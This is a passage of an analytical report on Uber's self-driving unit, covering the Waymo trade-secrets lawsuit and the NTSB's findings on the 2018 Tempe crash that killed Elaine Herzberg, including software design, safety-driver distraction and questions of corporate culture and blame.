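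The second half of Waymo's case, that its information had reached Uber's lidar, was much weaker. Alsup called Waymo's patent claims meritless, because its expert had predicted the design of Uber's lidar from the misdirected drawings and got it wrong. Waymo also claimed 121 trade secrets, and Alsup dismissed the first on the list as "Optics 101". But he was troubled that the laser diodes on the circuit boards of Uber's current lidar, Fuji, followed the same specifications as on Waymo's. An Uber engineer testified that one of these choices had mattered little even in Waymo's design and "was easy to type", which Alsup did not believe. He concluded that some of Waymo's information had probably reached Uber's lidar, though he was judging incomplete evidence at an early stage.

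His order required Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar and do everything in its power to make him return the files by 31 May. But it let Uber continue developing Fuji and keep the two suspicious features until the trial.

### The dismissal, the trial and the settlement

Levandowski had stepped down as head of ATG in late April but stayed at Uber. That month, Uber's lawyers had asked him for two personal laptops on which he did Uber work. He refused, relying on his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Uber fired him on 30 May, giving this refusal as one of its reasons. It did not accuse him of stealing anything, an accusation that would have damaged its own defence.

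The trial was due in October 2017, and Alsup postponed it twice. The first delay came after Uber belatedly found about 15,000 emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents from Levandowski's time at Otto. The second came after federal prosecutors told Alsup about Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee. In a 37-page letter, Jacobs's lawyer had accused the company of destroying evidence and spying on competitors. Uber had received the letter in May and should have given it to Waymo, but had not.

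Alsup was also losing patience with Waymo. In January 2018 he wrote that it had "whined" at every turn and that its interest in Uber's general bad behaviour suggested it might not be able to prove its case. By then Waymo had cut its 121 claimed secrets to eight. Alsup ruled that the trial would not be about Uber's "litigation practices or corporate culture".

Waymo was seeking $1.8 billion when Kalanick testified on 6 and 7 February 2018. *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the companies settled early on 9 February, just before the fifth day of the trial. According to The Irish Times' *Uber apologises as company settles Waymo trade secrets lawsuit*, they had nearly agreed on $500 million earlier that week, but Uber's board did not approve the deal. Waymo instead received 0.34 per cent of Uber's shares, and Uber agreed not to put Waymo's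 confidential information into its cars. Khosrowshahi expressed "regret" for the way Uber had handled the Otto purchase, but said he did not believe Uber had used any of Waymo's secrets.

### The criminal case

In 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. In March 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count, and Alsup sentenced him that August to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. He now works at Kalanick's company Atoms.

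People often read too much about Uber into Levandowski's guilty plea. He admitted stealing a spreadsheet that tracked the progress of Google's project, not a lidar design. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts and never charged Uber.

Google also won about $179 million from Levandowski in a separate arbitration over his departure, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. He then tried to make Uber pay under the indemnity, but Uber disputed the claim.

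### What the affair cost the programme

The settlement shares were worth $245 million at the $72 billion valuation of Uber that the two companies used, and about $165 million at the price SoftBank had just paid for Uber's existing shares. The Financial Times estimated that the litigation cost Uber close to $350 million in total, as The Next Web reported. Legal fees and the dispute with Levandowski probably account for much of the difference. Even $350 million is a little less than Uber spent on self-driving research in 2017. Uber settled in shares of the whole company, so the lawsuit did not directly take this money from ATG.

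The lawsuit probably also took up a lot of management time, though this is harder to measure. Alsup let Waymo's lawyers inspect Uber's lidar work, including its source code and engineers' notes, and question more witnesses. A court official could visit Uber's offices to check that Levandowski stayed away from lidar. Waymo carried out 11 inspections, and Uber told the court that it had run "a massive investigation" of its own. In April 2017 Eric Meyhofer replaced Levandowski, becoming ATG's fifth leader in little more than two years.

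There is less evidence that the lawsuit delayed Uber's lidar. Uber had abandoned Spider, the lidar project it inherited from Otto, in October 2016, four months before Waymo sued, and Alsup allowed work on Fuji to continue. ATG could also run its tests with purchased lidar, as it did on the car that crashed in Tempe. Its worst known problems in 2018 and 2020 were in software. ATG's ambitious target for March 2018 suggests that its cars improved during the lawsuit, although IEEE Spectrum wrote that the suit had stalled Uber's self-driving development.

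ATG also lost experienced people, some of them before Waymo sued. By December 2016, three senior engineers whom Uber had recruited from Pittsburgh's robotics institutions had left, according to CleanTechnica (2016). One of them, Peter Rander, left in September, a month after Uber put Levandowski above the existing directors, Raffi Krikorian and Bares. Rander went on to co-found Argo AI, a competitor that Ford financed. The timing suggests that some of the Pittsburgh staff resented their new boss, and engineers are known to have thought his target for driverless cars too aggressive. But this evidence of resentment is circumstantial, and new self-driving companies were also offering such people a great deal of money.

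More departures followed in 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Charlie Miller, a senior engineer in the self-driving unit, left on 3 March, Krikorian on 15 March, and McClendon, the executive Levandowski had talked to in 2015, on 19 March. Sherif Marakby, a former Ford executive who had worked on the cars for a year, left on 17 April, and neither he nor Uber gave a reason (*Uber Has Just Lost Another High-Profile Executive*, Fortune, 2017). Several of Otto's engineers also moved to competitors. The lawsuit cannot explain all of these losses, because Waymo sued four days after Susan Fowler published her account of harassment at Uber, and executives with no connection to the cars were leaving in the same weeks.

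### What Kalanick knew

In his defence, Kalanick told the jury that he had never read the indemnity agreement or the papers for the $592 million purchase, because he signed hundreds of documents. He said he had not read the Stroz report either. "I wasn't aware of it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kalanick tells court he 'wasn't aware' of Uber report*.

But Kalanick did not need the report to know that Levandowski had Google's files. In a written answer to Waymo in June 2017, Uber said that on about 11 March 2016, a month before it signed the binding agreement, Levandowski had told Kalanick and others that he had five discs of Google information. Kalanick told him not to bring any Google information into Uber. Soon afterwards Levandowski said he had destroyed the discs.

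Kalanick's answer is the best evidence in his favour, because he would hardly have told Levandowski in front of colleagues to keep the files out if he had wanted them. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that destroying the discs could have been a way to avoid using stolen secrets or to hide them. Hundreds of text messages among Kalanick, Levandowski, Ron and Uber's Nina Qi had also disappeared. Alsup ruled that Uber had a duty to keep the messages, but left open whether it had meant to deprive Waymo of evidence. The companies settled before he decided that question.

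The surviving messages do not help Kalanick much. While negotiating the deal, Levandowski wrote to him about taking "all the shortcuts we can find". Another executive's meeting notes recorded Kalanick's instructions to find and use "cheat codes". Kalanick said a cheat code was an elegant solution to a new problem, while Waymo's lawyer said it was a way to skip the work. Neither phrase proves that anyone wanted stolen files, and people hurrying to catch up with a competitor often talk like this.

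Kalanick's conduct after Waymo sued is harder to defend. On 29 March 2017, in a meeting with an Uber lawyer, Levandowski told him that he had downloaded the files. According to Courthouse News, Levandowski said he wanted to show he had earned a bonus from Google. Kalanick left him in charge of ATG for about four more weeks, and Levandowski stayed on Uber's payroll for two months. This fits the protection of high performers that Fowler had described and the Holder report later tried to end.

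### Whether other companies did the same

Recruiting a competitor's engineers was normal in the industry, and California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Kalanick was therefore right on a narrow point in his answer to Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had accused Uber of taking his company's intellectual property. Kalanick replied, "Your people are not your IP," according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Kalanick*.

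Other companies also had disputes about what recruits had brought with them. In January 2017 Tesla accused Sterling Anderson, a co-founder of Aurora and former head of Tesla's driver-assistance programme, of taking confidential data and recruiting its staff. Tesla and Aurora settled within three months, and Aurora paid $100,000 for an audit but admitted nothing. In 2020 Zoox settled with Tesla and acknowledged that some of its recruits had Tesla documents about warehouse procedures when they joined. Neither company had a founder like Kalanick, so carelessness about competitors' files was not unique to Uber under him.

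The indemnity was more unusual, and Kalanick testified that he had never seen such a clause in another agreement. Uber had recognised before the purchase that its recruits might have stolen from Waymo, agreed to bear the cost if they had, and gone ahead. It had treated cities' taxi rules in much the same way. The indemnity is stronger evidence for the culture explanation than Greyball is, because it concerns ATG itself and Kalanick led the negotiations. But a much less aggressive company might have taken the same risk if it, like Kalanick, had feared losing the race for self-driving cars.

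The settlement left the central accusation undecided. A columnist in Fortune (2018) thought that Uber had been deceitful but had probably not stolen Waymo's technology and built it into its cars. Two facts support that view. Waymo cut its list of alleged trade secrets from 121 to eight, and repeated searches did not find its files at Uber. But Alsup thought that Uber might have caused the gaps in Waymo's evidence by deleting or withholding material, so the weakness of Waymo's case does not prove that Uber was innocent.

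## The fatal crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, five weeks after Uber settled with Waymo, an ATG test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she wheeled a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself round a regular test loop. Rafaela Vasquez, the vehicle operator and only person inside, was looking down.

The crash is better evidence than the Waymo case of whether ATG's habits put others in danger, because it depended on choices by the people who built the cars and ran the tests, while the Waymo case depended on decisions that Kalanick made himself. The NTSB had the car's recordings, video of the operator and documents from ATG, and its findings are far more detailed than any press account.

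### What the car recorded

Mill Avenue has two northbound through lanes at that point. The car was in the right-hand one, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 10 feet into the road and the car was about 350 feet away.

The NTSB worked out from the car's data how the automated driving system classified her at each moment, and where it expected her to go:

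| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
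| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system had not determined that it needed to avoid her. It then planned to steer round her to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she had moved further into the lane, so that plan no longer worked and the system registered an emergency. It withheld braking for the next second. The car was slowing slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

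The system sounded an alarm and started to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Herzberg died at the scene.

### Why the software misjudged her path

A person in dark clothes pushing a bicycle side-on to the sensors at night is hard to classify, and the NTSB accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. But a system can often estimate where an object is heading without classifying it, as long as it keeps a record of where the object was a moment earlier.

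Each time ATG's software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. After each change, it therefore treated Herzberg as if she had just appeared, with no known direction, and predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" a little longer, it expected her to continue north along the lane, beside the car. It kept switching between these two wrong predictions, neither of which put her in the car's path.

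She was 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact, and she entered the left through lane 1.7 seconds later. By the NTSB's measurements of the road, she had walked about 10 feet in that time, a brisk pace. At the same pace she would have reached the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the system first placed her there. A straight line through those two positions would have predicted the collision.

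Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still infer from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

ATG knew that people crossed between junctions but had not designed its software for it. Its trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they regularly met real ones. Where Herzberg crossed, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs told people to use the crosswalk. She broke Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB thought that the methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgement. The NTSB recorded no reason from ATG for leaving jaywalkers out of the software's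 design or for discarding an object's past positions. In a simulation that ATG ran after changing both, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit her.

### The one-second pause

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. Because of the limit on the rate of increase, which engineers call jerk, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking.

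In an emergency, the system held back from braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. ATG called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert that the pause had begun. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent a collision. If it would not, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

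The car therefore did least in the worst emergencies. By definition, an emergency already needed more braking than the system would apply, and after the car had driven towards the hazard for another second, it would need even more. Unless the hazard turned out to be false or moved away, the design depended on the operator to avoid a crash.

ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make a violent manoeuvre to avoid something that was not there. The worry was reasonable. ATG had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the NTSB did not say that sudden braking had caused these. The Drive gave a different explanation, claiming that engineers wanted to give Khosrowshahi a smooth ride, although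 fewer false alarms would have done that too.

The NTSB accepted that a short pause may be reasonable in a system still under development. But it objected to combining the pause with the rule against braking hard to soften a crash, because together they left little to protect a pedestrian if the operator was not watching.

### How much difference braking would have made

When the system registered the emergency, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Suppose that it had immediately braked at a constant 7 m/s². The square of its speed at impact would be the square of its starting speed minus twice the braking multiplied by the distance:

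19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 65

The square root of 65 is about 8 metres per second, so the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph.

But ATG's limit on jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, ruled that out. Braking that started from zero and grew by 5 m/s² each second would have slowed the car by only 3.7 metres per second before it reached her. It would have hit her at about 35 mph, or perhaps 32 if its slowing for the turn is included, instead of the actual 39 mph. Under ATG's own limits, the one-second pause therefore added only about 4 to 7 mph to the impact speed, and the jerk limit mattered more than the pause.

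The time lost before the emergency mattered most. When the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. If the system had predicted her path correctly and begun braking then, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit.

Braking would also have given Herzberg more time to get out of the car's path. Macrae (2022) noted in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that, by police calculations, she needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to be clear of the car. Constant braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for her to walk roughly that distance. She might therefore have escaped, even though the car could not have stopped in time.

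### The emergency brakes that ATG switched off

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. ATG designed its cars so that Volvo's systems worked when a person was driving and switched off when ATG's system took over.

Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking while ATG's system was driving. Volvo's radars and ATG's used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems. These were real problems, but ATG and Volvo had solved both by the time ATG resumed road testing nine months after the crash. ATG could probably have solved them earlier if it had thought Volvo's braking system was important enough.

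Volvo simulated what its systems would have done on Mill Avenue, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on the video of the crash. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo's system would therefore have started braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's system registered the emergency. The results were much better because Volvo's system would have braked without ATG's pause or limits. In the 17 successful variations, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its way.

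Volvo was testing its own product, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at nearly 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph limit of Volvo's system for responding to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, found much the same on a closed course. It used the same model of Volvo at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. If ATG had left Volvo's system on, Herzberg would probably have survived, or at least had a much better chance.

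### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had worked for ATG since June 2017. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the loop 73 times in automated mode. ATG had never disciplined her and had rewarded her for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded the safety driver throughout the trip. For 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing the television programme *The Voice* for the whole trip.

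Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no interaction with her at that time. Fox News reported that her lawyers later argued in court that, while the show was playing, she had been looking at a messaging app used by Uber's employees. If they were right, a work message had distracted her, which would make Uber look worse. But she had first given a different explanation, and her job was to watch the road in either case.

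Police video from the car makes the scene look darker than it was. In it, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look unavoidable. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer of similar height to Herzberg, in similar clothes, who was holding a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see her from 637 feet away.

The radar detected Herzberg while the car was coming out of a bend, so the NTSB did not assume that an attentive operator would have seen her that early. When the road straightened, she was 243 feet ahead and 3.9 seconds away. An operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

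### Why operators stop watching

Vasquez was streaming a television programme at the wheel, and the NTSB called her long look away from the road on the earlier lap a clear case of deliberate distraction. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which researchers had already found in air traffic control, aircraft crashes and industrial monitoring.

Experts consulted for the University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* thought that a person monitoring a machine could concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most. This estimate came from discussions, not experiments. ATG, however, required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving and recommended one after two and a half. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes by the time of the crash.

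Operators could become complacent even though the car often needed help, because its failures were frequent enough to be dangerous but too infrequent to hold most people's attention. At ATG's Arizona target of 13 miles per intervention, which it was struggling to reach, an operator would have to act only about once a lap. On the night of the crash, the system handed control back to Vasquez 19 minutes before the impact, and she took the wheel within three seconds. She did not need to intervene again until the crash.

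### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began her training, ATG still put two people in each car. It moved to a single operator in September and October 2017, and on 25 October her training switched from logging events to working alone at the wheel.

ATG told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. It also argued that the new tablet had made logging easy enough for one person, since recording an event took only one or two touches of the screen.

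The NTSB agreed that the tablet made logging simpler, but found that the change made testing more dangerous. The driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second person could also have spotted hazards, and their presence would have reminded the driver to do the job. Few people would watch television on their phone for half an hour with a colleague working in the next seat.

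Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also thought the company had become complacent. In a separate statement he wrote that ATG had decided it could do without a second person because "everything was going so well". This is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. However, ATG had given a different reason, that it wanted more cars on the road, and some employees had warned against the change.

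This is where the crash comes closest to the culture that Kalanick's critics describe. A company that rewards speed would want more cars and more miles from the same number of staff. Macrae, who analysed 48 documents and news reports about the crash, noted reports that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible. ATG had also disbanded a team of specialist operators who tested the cars in difficult situations. Both details come from press reports, some of which relied on former staff, so they are weaker evidence than the NTSB's findings.

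### A unit with rules that nobody checked

ATG had no safety division, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, did this alongside other duties. It also had no formal safety plan that set out who was responsible for what. New software could go onto public roads without first passing a fixed set of tests on a closed track, according to Macrae, and operators who saw a danger had no power to stop the testing.

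ATG had rules, including a ban on using phones at the wheel, but it seldom checked whether operators followed them. Managers could review the video from inside each car, but they told the NTSB that they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported an operator. ATG could not document how often these reviews took place. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash.

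Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG's few checks caught 18 operators using phones. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. ATG's managers therefore knew that operators were using their phones, and more thorough checks would very probably have found more cases. In the middle of this period, they still went from two operators per car to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed phone use.

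ATG also failed to follow its own drug-testing policy, which required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash. Vasquez never took one, even on the night Herzberg died, although her supervisor came to the scene immediately. A police specialist saw no sign that she was impaired, so the missing test did not affect the crash, but the NTSB cited it as evidence of a poor commitment to safety. ATG's only guidance on tiredness was a memo to supervisors in February 2018.

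These failings do not look much like the misconduct in the rest of Uber. Greyball was deliberate deception, and Susan Fowler described managers who punished people for complaining. ATG encouraged operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, and the NTSB did not find that anyone had been afraid to do so. It found that ATG wrote rules and neglected to enforce them. Haste could explain this neglect, because checking hours of video adds no test miles, but so could inexperience. ATG was three years old, and few of the robotics researchers who built it had run anything like a bus company or an airline, where safety managers are routine.

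### The probable cause

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system. She had failed to do so, it found, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing factors at ATG:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
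- a lack of adequate ways to deal with operators' automation complacency

The NTSB attributed all of these failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

The NTSB put the operator's distraction first among the causes of the crash that killed Herzberg, but it traced every contributing factor at ATG to the unit's safety culture.

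The wording also limits what the finding can prove about Kalanick, because "its" refers to ATG. Section 2.2 of the NTSB's report, which analyses the safety culture, criticises only ATG and does not mention Kalanick or Khosrowshahi. The parent company appears in an earlier section, which briefly describes Uber's business and its six divisions. The NTSB (2019) made one recommendation to the company, to finish setting up a safety management system, and addressed it to Eric Meyhofer as chief executive of ATG.

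The NTSB's findings do not clear Kalanick or Khosrowshahi. The agency was investigating how ATG ran its tests and had little reason to ask where the unit's practices came from. A chief executive also helps to decide whether a division has the time and staff to test safely. But blaming the wider company's culture for the crash requires evidence from outside the NTSB's findings.

### Who took the blame

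The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the decision whether to charge the company went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019). She made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings about ATG's safety culture.

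Polk returned the case to Maricopa County to consider charges against the operator. She thought the video probably did not show the crash accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported, and the plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour afterwards.

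The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had proposed a name for this pattern before the crash, and the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* described her idea in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the person nearest to a failed automated system often absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. She defined a moral crumple zone as a case in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did.

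Elish's main examples of operators taking the blame were the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the control room gave operators misleading information about the reactor's cooling water, and they shut off pumps they should have left running. Early news reports blamed human error. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. Elish thought people were most likely to blame the operator just after a well-publicised accident, before investigators had finished. In Tempe, the police chief said soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, and that charges against the car's operator were possible.

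The idea fits Vasquez only in part, because she had a great deal of control and did not use it. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see what was happening, but she had an unobstructed view of Herzberg and working brakes. She knew that ATG banned phones at the wheel, and ATG had trained her to expect jaywalkers. The NTSB thought that an attentive person would probably have prevented the crash.

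Elish's idea is a much better fit for the job ATG gave the operator. ATG relied on its operators to make up for software that could not predict jaywalkers, the one-second pause, and Volvo's automatic braking, which it had switched off. It then removed the second operator and rarely checked on the one who remained. Elish questioned whether the role of safety driver was reasonable at all, given how badly people take over from machines in an emergency.

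The NTSB spread responsibility much more widely than the criminal courts did. Elish cited the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to hold any of them to account. ATG made separate decisions to create the pause, switch off Volvo's automatic braking and remove the second operator, and it could give a reason for each. Prosecuting a driver who watched her phone instead of the road is much simpler.

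## Whether the failings came from Kalanick or his successors

Kalanick had been gone for nine months when the test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and ATG removed the second operator after he left. Critics who blame his company culture for the crash therefore have to show that the culture outlasted him. The obvious alternative is that his successors made their own mistakes.

### Who was in charge

Eric Meyhofer took over ATG when Anthony Levandowski stepped down in late April 2017, and reported to Kalanick for about eight weeks. Uber then had no permanent chief executive until the board chose Khosrowshahi in August.

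| Date | Event | Head of ATG | Uber's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Uber tests in San Francisco without a permit, loses its registrations there and moves the cars to Arizona | Levandowski | Kalanick |
| January to March 2017 | ATG quadruples its weekly test miles to about 20,000 | Levandowski | Kalanick |
| June 2017 | Kalanick resigns | Meyhofer | Vacant until August |
| September to October 2017 | ATG goes from two operators per car to one | Meyhofer | Khosrowshahi |
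| Early 2018 | ATG aims to win approval for a self-driving service in Arizona by the end of the year | Meyhofer | Khosrowshahi |
| 13 March 2018 | Robbie Miller, an ATG manager, warns executives about safety | Meyhofer | Khosrowshahi |
| 18 March 2018 | A test car kills Herzberg | Meyhofer | Khosrowshahi |
| May 2018 | Uber closes its Arizona test centre | Meyhofer | Khosrowshahi |
| 20 December 2018 | ATG returns to public roads | Meyhofer | Khosrowshahi |

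Khosrowshahi had been chief executive for only a few weeks when ATG began sending operators out alone. No published account describes him ordering the change. ATG needed a new tablet before one person could do both operators' jobs, so some of the planning may date from Kalanick's time.

### The push for miles

Former employees recalled in Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) that managers told ATG's operators throughout 2017 to "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous goals". He said that ramping up quickly "at the time was what Uber was good at", which is the closest anyone at ATG has come to attributing the haste to the parent company.

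The push for test miles began under Kalanick, but ATG's cars drove most of their miles after he left. They had covered one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December, according to CityLab (2018). By the time of the crash they had passed three million, Matousek reported in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*. About two-thirds of the miles came in the six months before the crash. In late 2017 the cars were driving 84,000 miles a week, four times as many as in March of that year.

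Sending operators out alone helped make this possible. It let ATG double the miles it got from each pair of operators, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Uber told Wired that cost played no part in the decision, and told Matousek that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. Barentine said a lone operator would normally test only more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". One operator emailed Meyhofer about it. A software engineer compared the new arrangement to letting drivers look at a phone for 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

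ATG was hurrying towards a launch. ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*, which summarised a New York Times report of August 2018, describes internal documents showing that managers hoped to have regulators' permission for trials of a self-driving ride service in Arizona by the end of 2018. The cars were struggling to go 13 miles without help, so this date was about as unrealistic as Levandowski's plan to have empty cars in San Francisco by January 2017.

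### "Dara's ride"

Khosrowshahi, who had at first considered closing ATG, planned to visit the Phoenix area in April 2018. The Arizona team saw the visit as a critical chance to show its progress, according to the New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing. Staff called the trip "Dara's ride" or "Dara's run".

Some employees said the ride affected how the cars braked. According to an Ars Technica article citing Business Insider, which TonyAlmeida quoted in the forum post *Uber self-driving team was preparing for CEO demo before fatal crash*, Uber asked ATG's engineers to consider "rider experience metrics" and try to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride. Two days later, an email announced that ATG was turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Managers restored some of the swerving ability a few weeks later, but not the hard braking. Matousek and Bort wrote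 in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that employees and internal documents indicated the change was partly meant to impress Khosrowshahi.

Managers said at the time that the change was for safety, because a car that braked or swerved for no reason could confuse other drivers. They had reason to be concerned. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, Ryan Kelley, an operator in Pittsburgh, recalled a day in December 2017 when new software made his car brake hard for anyone walking on the pavement. After three hours he had a pounding headache and then tunnel vision. The manager responsible for safety went out in the car himself, felt the braking and suspended the route until engineers had fixed the problem.

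The one-second pause that the NTSB found was also less drastic than a complete ban on hard braking. Fewer false alarms would have made the cars both safer for drivers behind them and more comfortable for passengers, so the two-day gap between the messages does not prove which aim came first. No one has reported that Khosrowshahi asked for a smooth ride or knew what ATG had done to the brakes.

Days before the crash, he and other executives attended a leadership summit in Pittsburgh. ATG's briefing impressed them, and they left convinced that Uber should press ahead with self-driving cars, ABC15 reported.

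### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager who had worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed an 890-word warning to seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and Jon Thomason, the vice president of software. Efrati published the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), Efrati's outlet, The Information, checked Miller's claims with current and former employees.

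*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes Miller as writing that the "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage." He said the software was dangerous, some operators lacked proper training, and ATG kept people who made repeated mistakes. He wanted a second operator back in every car and a much smaller fleet.

Miller wrote that ATG's cars were damaged nearly every other day in February, or about 14 times. ATG's list for the NTSB contained only 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over 18 months. Miller was probably also counting small knocks and accidents while a person was driving, so his figure is better evidence about the operators than about the software. The NTSB's findings support him on discipline, since ATG had dismissed only half of the operators it caught using phones.

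Five days was too short to retrain 254 operators, but ATG could have parked the cars while it looked into the warning, as it parked them within a day of the crash. The email is strong evidence that ATG's leaders knew of specific dangers, and it weakens any defence that these were clear only in hindsight. Efrati did not name Khosrowshahi among the recipients, so he may have heard only the encouraging account given at the summit.

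### Reports of a "toxic" unit

In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with half a dozen people who worked at Uber on the day of the crash. At a company meeting the following week, more than 130 employees voted for a question asking whether ATG was really "toxic", with "missed warning signs" and "rampant infighting". Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* printed a transcript of the answers.

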